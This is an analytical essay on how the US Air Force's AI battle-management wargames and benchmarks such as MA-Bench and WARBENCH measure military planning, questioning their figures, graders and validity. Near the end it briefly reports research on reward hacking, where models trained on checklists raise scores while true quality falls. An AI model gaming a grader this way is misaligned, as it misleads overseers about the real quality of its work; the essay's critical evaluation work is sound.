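DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how the experiments usually run. Battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with the tools they use at home, while software developers watch to learn how they work. The developers then spend two weeks writing AI tools and trying them on similar scenarios, and battle managers tell them what to improve. Each of the 2025 experiments dealt with a single kind of decision.

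### DASH-1 and DASH-2

In DASH-1, held in April, the tools suggested what a force could do about something it had found, such as strike, rescue or resupply it. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the ABMS team, said that crews with the tools decided seven times faster, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions with about the same error rate as people. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), also says that the crews worked first without the tools and then with them on similar scenarios, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The Army's trial of CADET at Fort Leavenworth controlled for this by having two groups swap methods.

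DASH-2, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for a known target. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on ABMS, told reporters that people produced three options in about 16 minutes while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts this at a 400-fold difference in options per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, gave a much smaller figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, where he said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The 400-fold figure is partly due to the software producing ten options to the crew's three, and the extra seven help only if the commander can use them.

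Claude also said that not all of the AI's options were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor in particular weather. The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on par with human performance. Both statements can be true, because some of the crews' options may not have been viable either. But Henley gives no error rate for the crews, so readers cannot tell whether the software and the crews both did well or both did badly.

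The release does give one tool's score. Changing a single algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is hypothetical, and developers who have seen which answers were wrong can often find a change that corrects them. Only a test on new problems could show whether the corrected tool would reach 90%.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would not work. Joint doctrine also expects a staff's options to differ in substance, so swapping one aircraft for an identical one at the same base would hardly count as a new option. Neither Henley nor Ohlund says how many of the 300 differed in substance.

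Somebody has to check the options before anyone acts on them. If an officer needs two minutes for each, checking all ten of Claude's fast options would take 20 minutes, longer than the crew needed to write three by hand. But the tools ranked their suggestions, so the officer could start at the top and stop at the first one that works. If 70% are valid, this takes about three minutes on average and keeps most of the time saved. The saving therefore depends on how quickly officers can find the errors, and Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch.

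### The result of DASH-3

The task in DASH-3, held in September 2025, was to build what the Air Force calls a battle course of action. According to the solicitation on GovernmentContracts.us, which invited companies to take part, the planner begins with a weapon already matched to a purpose, then works out what other support the mission needs and the sequence of events for everyone involved. For a bomber, this could mean finding a tanker, a jamming aircraft and a safe route. The task involves a good deal more than choosing a weapon, but much less than deciding whether to drive north or dig in, as Halpin's division commander had to do.

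Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, along with six company teams and one team from the host squadron. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's release, gives the official figures.

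| | Military crews | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | about 19 minutes | under one minute |
| Share viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool only) |

Ohlund also called the machine's recommendations "up to 90% faster", although going from 19 minutes to less than one saves about 95%. The difference hardly matters in practice, but it suggests that the two statements come from different measurements.

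### Who decided what was valid

Henley does not identify the people who judged the options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, which includes a follow-up interview with Ohlund, says only that the Air Force evaluated them. After the earlier sprints, according to DefenseScoop, the host squadron analysed the results and passed them to the ABMS team and other leaders. If the squadron also analysed the DASH-3 results, it was grading an experiment in which its own programmers had competed. That would not make the grades wrong, but it would be a reason for an outside check.

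The Air Force has not published the test either. Ohlund says the tools considered risk, fuel, time, routes and which aircraft should fly together. A scorer could check fuel and timing with arithmetic, but "tactically valid" sounds more like an officer's opinion, and the CADET judges often disagreed with one another. Because a single percentage covers both, readers cannot tell how much of the 49-point gap comes from arithmetic checks and how much from opinion.

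It is also unclear whether the judges knew which options came from software. Neither Henley nor Ohlund mentions any attempt to disguise the plans the way the CADET team did.

The number of options is missing too, though the percentages set a lower limit. If each percentage is simply the share of options that were valid, the crews produced at least 21 options (10 valid, or 48%) and the tool at least 29 (28 valid, or 97%). Even with samples that small, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 28–68% for the crews and 83–99% for the tool, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. This assumes that the options were independent, which is doubtful. A crew that misread the range of one missile could have made several options invalid, while a tool that had the range right would have got all of them right.

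The solicitation's questions for the experiment included how many decision opportunities the planners would recognise or miss, but Henley reports no such count for DASH-3. The share of valid options cannot replace that count, because a tool that suggests only short flights with plenty of fuel would score well while missing the bold option a commander needed. Like plan duration in ACCES, this measure can give a high score to a planner who attempts little.

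A fuller report may exist inside the government. G2Xchange's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025) lists a form for a "Scientific and Technical Report" among the contract documents for the series, which suggests that the Air Force expected technical reports from the companies. No such report on DASH-3 appears to be public. The scores of the other tools and the number of people in the crews also appear to be unpublished.

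### What the caveats do to the comparison

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the comparison needed caveats, several of which concern the 48%. The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training. The problems combined air, space, cyber and naval forces, and the crews had an hour to solve them. Most of the participants knew mainly air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. During DASH-2, a battle manager had told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. In a real headquarters, the crews could ask a naval officer about the drifting ship. The 48% is therefore a score for air battle managers working partly outside their own jobs.

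Breaking Defense rightly points out that the problems were also new to the software. But if DASH-3 followed the usual routine, the developers had watched the crews' first run and then had two weeks to adapt their tools to similar scenarios. The crews had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers.

The organisers also put the crews under stress by demanding a plan at once. This is a reasonable way to test who plans better in an emergency, since real battle managers work under pressure and software does not tire or panic. But it makes the result a poor guide to planning that takes days, when a staff has time to find its own mistakes.

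Unfamiliar data also handicapped the crews. Battle managers normally work on classified networks with real performance data, but the companies' software would have needed months to gain access to them. The experiment therefore used unclassified approximations, and the crews had to set aside figures they knew and learn substitutes. Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered the new information under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. If memory explains much of the gap, a searchable table and a fuel calculator might have closed part of it without any AI. Testing a third group of crews with those aids would have shown how much.

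The 97% is the best tool's score. The highest of several scores tends to overstate a tool's true validity rate, even when all the tools are equally good. If six tools each had a true rate of 85% and judges scored 30 options from each, the top score would average about 93%. Selection alone could not turn 48% into 97%, but the other tools may have been much worse than the best one, and the Air Force compared the best tool with typical human performance. If the crews' scores ranged from 30% to 66% around their average of 48%, the matching comparison for the best tool would be the best crew's 66%.

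The company behind that tool had also prepared the data. Ohlund said it had normalised all of it, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form the software could use. The score therefore reflects skilled human work as well as the tool, but the time of under a minute excludes that work. If the preparation had taken one person eight hours, it would add 24 minutes to each of 20 problems, more than the crews needed to plan by hand. Spread over 1,000 problems with the same data, it would add only about half a minute to each. In a war, the time added per problem would depend on how often someone had to prepare new data because the enemy had moved or a base had closed.

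Finally, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the ABMS team's model. A tool could choose the best tanker for a strike and produce a valid option even if the strike was on the wrong target. Errors can also build up across the steps. If each step independently went right 97% of the time, all 13 would go right 67% of the time. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

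Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, the host squadron's commander, told DefenseScoop that some tools had previously given wrong answers because the Air Force had not supplied data on weather, which a person would consider automatically. The simulation in DASH-3 still did not fully include weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. Henley does not say whether an option lost its "valid" rating if it ignored these closures and delays.

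### Why 97% valid is not a 97% chance of success

A valid plan can still fail. The bomber may have enough fuel, the right weapon and a tanker in the right place, and then meet a missile battery that nobody had found. If we assume that plans which are not viable always fail, the chance of success for an option picked at random is

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{viable}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{viable}).$$

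DASH-3 estimated only the first factor. The second depends on the enemy, and the Air Force has published no estimate of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool's viable plans are predictable and so succeed only 40% of the time, while the crews' viable plans succeed 80% of the time.

| Planner | Viable | Viable plans that succeed (invented) | Success if nobody checks | Success if someone removes unworkable plans |
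|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI tool | 97% | 40% | 39% | 40% |
| Military crew | 48% | 80% | 38% | 80% |

The two planners are almost equal without a check, despite the large gap in validity, but the crew's plans are twice as good with one. These numbers are only illustrative. The real tools' viable plans could just as well have been better than the crews', since the published percentages fit either case.

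The score is still useful. If viable plans from both sources succeeded half the time, an unchecked plan from the tool would succeed 49% of the time and one from the crew 24%. Crews in a hurry may not have time to check. If a crew writes three options, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, none will be workable 14% of the time. This would almost never happen with the tool. An order that sends aircraft out without enough fuel to return can kill people without any enemy action, so software that prevents such orders is worth having even if it cannot tell whether a plan would win.

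That argument supports using software to check plans at least as strongly as it supports using software to write them. Software that can check whether its own option is feasible could check a crew's option in the same way, and the crew could then correct it. Of the human options, 52% failed, but many of those might have needed only a different tanker or a later take-off. A pass-or-fail score counts an option with a small, fixable error the same as a hopeless one.

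It also leaves out how much work a passing plan still needs. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions", good foundations that were not perfect. Her 80% was an impression of how complete those outputs were, not a probability of success, and it does not contradict the 97%.

### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three kinds of decision from the 2025 series in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that the operators acted as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is a good way to improve software quickly, but it is nearly the opposite of a blind test, because the evaluators had helped to shape what they were evaluating. One captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50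 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. Henley also quotes the research lead as seeing a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of the options, but gives no number for either.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the analysis of MASH was unfinished and that early trends showed much faster decisions. He said this confirmed the potential for more viable options. No figure comparable to the 97% seems to have followed.

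Another DASH took place in July. G2Xchange describes it as centred on a decision called "Posture and Sustain Assets", which, judging by its name, concerns where forces stand ready and how to keep them supplied. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, mentions software that showed measurements of the process after each trial, but gives no results. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer" that require people to weigh trade-offs. These are closer to the problems commanders face, but a test of validity will be less useful on such problems because it cannot rank the workable answers.

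### From faster options to smaller staffs

The figures from DASH-3 spread quickly. The trade site ClearanceJobs described the experiment within weeks, in *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026). By October 2026, the figures had also appeared in *The Machine Staff*, an essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks. It opens with the 97% and the 48% and argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, which would make the staff easier to disperse and hide.

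The essay is careful in several respects. It explains viability as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. It qualifies the comparison by noting that a single vendor had cleaned up the data and that the sprint lasted only two weeks. It also warns that an enemy could feed the software decoys and false signals, and that officers may trust polished output they cannot easily check. But both qualifiers concern the software's score. Neither covers the crews' conditions, which included working outside their training, under deliberate stress and with substitute data. Readers would need to know this before concluding that human planners get more than half their options wrong.

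The essay also draws a conclusion about a large task from a small one. In DASH-3, crews arranged support for particular missions within an hour. A headquarters staff plans campaigns over days or weeks, argues with other headquarters, and keeps working when someone is killed or a network fails. To find out whether a smaller staff could do this with AI, the Pentagon would have to compare it with a full staff, which DASH-3 did not do. The essay calls for a pilot in a real headquarters, which could provide that comparison if another headquarters did the same work with its usual staff.

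Companies also make claims about planning speed. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's website that advertises an e-book, promises to cut planning time by 36%. It cites results from Thunderforge at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. Thunderforge is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. The page does not say which planning tasks were involved or how the time was measured. The figure is also ambiguous, because cutting 100 hours of planning by 36% leaves 64 hours, while working 36% faster leaves about 74.

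Either would save time, but the page includes no measure of whether the plans were better or worse. Time can matter a lot to a staff like the one in the ACCES exercise, whose orders took longer to write than its plans lasted. A 36% cut would have reduced its median wait for an order from 5.8 hours to 3.7, so the orders would have reached the units while more of the staff's information was still current. But if the staff had saved those two hours by skipping the comparison of options, its plans might have failed even sooner.

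## MA-Bench and the expert checklist

Scale AI has also tried to measure how good AI planning is. In October 2026, three of its researchers and a colleague at the firm Data Machines released MA-Bench, a test of mission analysis. In the test, a language model reads the documents for an invented crisis and writes the brief that defines the staff's problem.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues assume that operational planning has no outcome an outsider can verify, so MA-Bench instead uses a checklist that planning experts wrote for each crisis. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* similarly argues that a tester can put a price on each software fault a model repairs, but not on a military option that has to balance the mission against the risk to the force.

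### Ten invented crises

Each of the ten scenarios has a packet of ten to twelve documents, about 6,000 to 40,000 words in all. Like the material a real staff would receive, the packet includes orders from higher command, an intelligence summary, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The scenarios use real places and governments but fictional events. In Operation Gulf Guardian, Russia and China veto a United Nations force to protect civilians in Cuba. The American president then declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast, and the staff must also prepare for a regime change he has not yet decided on.

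The researchers made the packets incomplete on purpose. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures from different offices do not match, so a good brief has to point out what is uncertain. They also left out documents that a staff would write after its mission analysis, because those would give away the answers.

The model receives the packet and a list of twelve topics to cover, from the higher headquarters' intent to the criteria for comparing courses of action. It may use only the documents, and the researchers cut anything beyond 3,000 words before grading.

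### 1,257 requirements

For each scenario, the experts wrote 74 to 170 *rubric items*, each a pass-or-fail requirement. An item has to cover one point, cite doctrine or the packet, and be clear enough to check from the brief alone. A brief gets no credit for style or layout.

The items fall into three tiers according to how directly the packet supports the answer. For 400 items, one document states the answer outright, for example that the president declared a no-fly zone. Another 406 require the model to combine several facts. The remaining 451 are planning judgements, which the researchers define as appearing in no document.

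That definition may not hold for every item. The paper's example of an inferred judgement is that the staff should keep the protection of civilians separate from the regime-change planning "in fact and in perception". An extract from the Gulf Guardian packet, printed a page earlier, states the same requirement in the same words, so a model could pass that item by copying. One example does not discredit the other 450 items, but it suggests that the tiers do not always distinguish finding a judgement from making one.

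Each item also has a weight for its importance.

| Severity | Weight | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 9 | 484 |
| Important | 5 | 536 |
| Slightly important | 2 | 80 |
| Detrimental | −5 | 82 |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | 75 |

The 157 items with negative weights describe specific mistakes. In one scenario, intelligence officers believe with moderate confidence that an Iranian proxy was responsible for an action, and a brief loses 9 points if it treats the proxy's responsibility as confirmed.

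### The price of a wrong move

Let $P$ be the required points and $N$ the listed wrong moves. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the brief satisfies requirement $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $m_j$ be 1 if the brief makes wrong move $j$. With weights $w$, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i s_i - \sum_{j \in N} |w_j|\, m_j}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}.$$

Suppose a small checklist has four requirements worth 9, 5, 5 and 2 and one wrong move worth 5. A brief that earns the 9 and one of the 5s but makes the wrong move scores

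$$\frac{9 + 5 - 5}{9 + 5 + 5 + 2} = \frac{9}{21} \approx 0.43.$$

Without the wrong move, it would have scored 14/21, or 0.67. A perfect brief scores 1, a blank page scores 0, and a brief that makes wrong moves and gets little else right can score below 0.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report the plain share of items that a model gets right, counting each wrong move it avoids as a correct item. A blank page avoids every wrong move, so it would get about 12% of the 1,257 items right. A model that scores 62% is therefore about 50 points above a blank page.

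A wrong move lowers the score only slightly because the checklist is so long. The positive weights add up to 7,196, or about 720 per scenario, so a critically detrimental move lowers the score by about 0.01. The researchers define such a move as one that partial credit "must not offset", yet in the formula, meeting one more critically important item offsets it exactly. A brief that met every requirement but made one critical mistake would score about 0.99, even if that mistake could wreck the operation. For this reason, the researchers publish the number of wrong moves separately.

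MA-Bench's weighted score puts the twenty models in almost the same order as the plain share of checklist items met, so the choice of weights, at least, makes little difference to the ranking. In COA-GPT's formula, by contrast, a slightly higher penalty for a lost unit could reverse the order of two plans.

### A judge without the documents

The grader is OpenAI's language model gpt-5.6. It receives the brief and the checklist, which includes the correct answer for each item, and lists the failed items with its evidence. Any item it doesn't list counts as a pass. For the wrong moves, however, a "pass" means that the mistake is present.

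The judge checks only whether a brief contains the points on the experts' checklist, and it never sees the packet. This prevents it from grading the brief against its own assessment of the crisis. But it can't detect an invented port or a miscopied date unless a checklist item covers it, so its verdicts don't establish whether the brief is accurate. It also can't give credit for a sound idea that the experts didn't think of.

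### What the models got right

The researchers tested twenty models, with at least three briefs per scenario from each. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Items right | Weighted score | Wrong moves per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62% | 0.57 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 58% | 0.54 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 0.49 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 0.34 | 5.0 |
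| Gemma 4 31B | 38% | 0.30 | 4.5 |

With only ten scenarios, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the results distinguish models at the top of the table from those at the bottom, but not models ranked next to each other.

Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs satisfied 58% of the requirements stated in a single document, 49% of those that combine several facts and 33% of those that need inference. They did best on the limits on what the force may do (72%) and worst on the information the commander will need for later decisions (31%). The models evidently describe a situation better than they anticipate the decisions a commander will face in it.

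About 60% of the failures on required points were outright omissions, and fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported statements. These figures come from a keyword search that could not classify 28% of the failures. The design also favours finding omissions. An item that requires a brief to include something usually fails because the brief omits it, and a judge without the packet has little chance of catching other errors. When the checklist named a wrong move, the models made it 27% of the time.

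The word limit also affects the scores. An average scenario has 110 required points, so a brief that covered them all would have about 27 words for each. When the researchers removed the limit, the average score rose by about 0.10 and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first, with 0.70. Longer briefs then tended to score higher, which was hardly true under the limit. So whether Muse Spark or Claude writes the better mission analysis depends partly on how much the commander is willing to read.

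### How far the graders agree

People could use these scores to support three different claims: that graders apply the checklist consistently, that it captures what doctrine asks for, and that a model with a higher score plans better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have much stronger evidence for the first claim than for the other two. They tested it by comparing the judge with human planners.

Raw agreement makes graders look more consistent than they are, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. *Kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

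$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the study, the planners' majority failed 66% of the items and the judge failed 57%. Two graders who failed items at those rates at random would agree on $0.66 \times 0.57 + 0.34 \times 0.43$, or about 52%. The judge and the majority in fact agreed on 78%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.78 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.54.$$

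Four planners with formal training in joint planning each gave 190 verdicts, one on each of 19 items for ten briefs. Like the judge, they did not see the packets. Their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. This works out to any two planners giving the same verdict a little over 70% of the time, and all four agreeing on roughly half of the items. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 items.

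The 78% excludes those 26 ties, which had no majority for the judge to match, so it describes the easier part of the sample. A fairer test leaves out one planner at a time and compares both that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three. On this test, the planners averaged a kappa of 0.52 and the judge 0.46. The researchers therefore reasonably describe the judge as equivalent to a fifth planner, though planners who disagree this often do not set a very high standard. The planners also had an easier task than the CADET judges, who had to grade whole plans rather than decide whether a brief contained a given point.

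The figure of 0.54 may be slightly too high because it is the best result from five combinations of model and prompt compared on these same verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.43 as a judge and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.34.

Agreement was lowest on wrong moves, with a kappa of 0.37 for detrimental items and 0.21 for critically detrimental ones. The published percentages imply that, among 42 such items, the planners' majority vote found 7 wrong moves and the judge found 19. If the planners were right, about two thirds of the judge's findings were false alarms, and the three to five wrong moves per brief in the main results could be badly inflated. But the planners may have been wrong. Their notes show that the reversed meaning of "pass" confused them. The researchers later corrected the wording of thirteen items but report no new study with the corrected items.

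This doubt hardly affects the overall scores, since four wrong moves, two of them critical, lower a brief's score by only about 0.04. The ranking also stayed nearly the same when Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded every brief, and no judge favoured models from its own company by more than 0.03. Random errors in single verdicts largely cancel out over the hundreds of items that go into a model's score.

Errors that all the graders share do not cancel out. The AI judges agreed with one another more than the planners did, which could mean that they read the items more carefully or that similar training gave them similar habits. Even perfect agreement would only show that the graders were measuring the same thing. If the experts had put the wrong points on the checklist, the scores would be misleading even if every grader applied it perfectly.

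### Whether the checklist captures doctrine

The main evidence that the items reflect doctrine is how the researchers produced them. Experts wrote the items, credentialed planners reviewed them, and each item cites a source. This is careful work, but the researchers did not have a second team write its own checklist for the same packet. Two competent teams might choose different requirements. If their lists overlapped by only half, some models might move several places in the ranking.

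One 5-point item from Gulf Guardian shows how much room there is to disagree. A table in the packet names seven governments that have offered help. Claude Opus 5 cited that part of the packet three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners", so it failed the item. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues argue that the verdict is right because a staff would need the names to call the embassies. Another officer might reply that a short brief should direct readers to the table instead of copying it.

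The British planners whom Rasmussen and colleagues interviewed would probably have judged Claude more favourably, since they valued a plan's reasoning over its detail. MA-Bench follows American doctrine, as its creators acknowledge. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that planners reason about operations in several ways and that AI may favour some while obscuring others. A model tuned to one country's checklist could have that effect.

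The models probably know the rules they fail to apply. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turned American texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions with an answer key. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both far older than the models at the top of MA-Bench, answered 95% correctly. The questions offered only three choices and came from different texts, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those from MA-Bench. Still, a model can evidently recognise a rule in a short question but miss its implications in a packet of twelve documents.

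### When lawyers write the checklist

The choice of experts can change the standard even more than the choice of country. The benchmark *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) used checklists by three experts in military law. Its 136 scenarios come from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. A model acts as the commander and writes a course of action, a later step than mission analysis. The model's *compliance score* is the share of legal constraints that its plans respect, and its *decision quality* score is based on its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops.

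The conflicts are historical, but Li and colleagues do not score a plan by how the conflict turned out. The real commander's result would be flawed evidence of a plan's quality for the same reasons as the results in Ukraine and Iran.

One scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Rebels, some of them children, hold a six-storey building that commands the government's supply road. If the building collapses, it will fall on a maternity hospital that shelters more than 800 people. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan was to confuse the rebels with a false radio message and then rush down the road. The plan also required soldiers to identify a hostile act before firing at anyone carrying a weapon. Li and colleagues criticise this requirement because it would paralyse exhausted troops in a dust storm. A lawyer worried about the children might give the plan credit for it. Both would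 presumably object to the plan's use of snipers to shoot at fuel cans near the hospital.

Gemini 3.1 Pro respected 85% of the legal constraints in WARBENCH but got only 41% of MA-Bench's items right, which put it eighteenth of twenty. A military lawyer could reasonably find the first result encouraging, while a chief of plans who saw the second would not want to rely on the model's brief. Only about 8% of MA-Bench's verdicts fall under the topic that covers limits on the force, so a model can do well there and still finish near the bottom.

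The two tests also treat refusals differently. Gemini declined about 10% of the WARBENCH scenarios, and its compliance score covers only those it answered. MA-Bench grades whatever the model delivers, so content filters lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score from about 0.51 to 0.43 by cutting off nine of its fifty briefs. A headquarters that needs an answer in every crisis would prefer MA-Bench's rule, but WARBENCH's shows more clearly how well a model plans when it does answer.

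Li and colleagues checked their AI judges against human experts on 27 scenarios and found that checklists helped the models apply the lawyers' standard. Five models matched the experts' verdict on legality 89% of the time on average with the checklists, compared with 71% when the models used their own judgement. Judging by the published error rates, about half of the plans were lawful, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.78 and 0.42.

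MA-Bench gives no such accuracy figures for decision quality, where the standard is harder to defend. A plan earns full marks for an "optimal" allocation of forces, but nobody has established which allocation was optimal. The lawyers' standard also leaves out much of what a commander needs, since a force that stayed in its barracks would violate few laws of war but fail in its mission to reopen the road.

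### From a higher score to better planning

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a higher score means a better mission analysis. They write that experts would have to read the packets and rate each brief as a whole to show this. They also want a few human-written briefs as a reference point for the scale, but they collected none because one brief takes a planning team a week or more. A human staff might get 50% of the items right or 90%, so the best model's 62% doesn't show whether AI is better or worse than officers at mission analysis.

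Evidence from law shows why the ratings are necessary. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers judged them, either by scoring each document on an expert checklist or by choosing the better of two. Checklist scores favoured the document intended to be better in 54% of pairs, compared with 67% for direct choice and 50% for guessing. When the researchers pooled the verdicts on each task, the checklist ranking had an average correlation of 0.15 with the intended order, compared with 0.91 for direct choice.

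However, the better documents were usually longer, and about two thirds of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length. If that share applied to all the pairs, direct choice without length as a cue would have been right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the checklist. "Better" also meant only that the researchers had told the model to write a better document. The experiment shows that experts can write and apply a checklist carefully without its total tracking the quality they had in mind, though it does not prove that checklists fail.

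Planners could run a similar test on MA-Bench. They would read a packet, compare two briefs of equal length without knowing the scores, and choose the one they would rather plan from. If they chose the higher-scoring brief 65% of the time, about 85 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing that result from coin-tossing. Judging whole briefs would also cover qualities that separate checklist items may miss. In an experiment described in Small Wars Journal, AI sped up mission analysis, but people still had to check its realism and make the final judgement.

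Such a test would still cover only mission analysis. Ukraine's planners would have earned credit on a checklist for foreseeing the minefields and the Russian helicopters, but the army lacked the means to deal with them.

Scores could also rise without any improvement in planning, because the researchers have published every packet and checklist. No model could have seen them before the release, but developers can now train on them, deliberately or by accident. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper from Scale AI's own research group, models trained on checklists gained mainly on items about completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and overall quality declined. In a September 2026 post, Scale Labs warns that the training judge can keep raising its scores as true quality falls. MA-Bench seems particularly exposed to this because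 it mostly rewards completeness.

Scale AI also sells planning tools. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that the Pentagon chose the company to lead the Thunderforge project. MA-Bench can grade a complete planning system as well as a bare model, so Scale AI could advertise its product with a score on a checklist it helped to write. Nothing in the published results suggests that the company biased the test in its favor, and outsiders can inspect every verdict. But buyers would have more reason to trust such a score if planners with no stake in the company had first confirmed that they preferred to use the high-scoring briefs.
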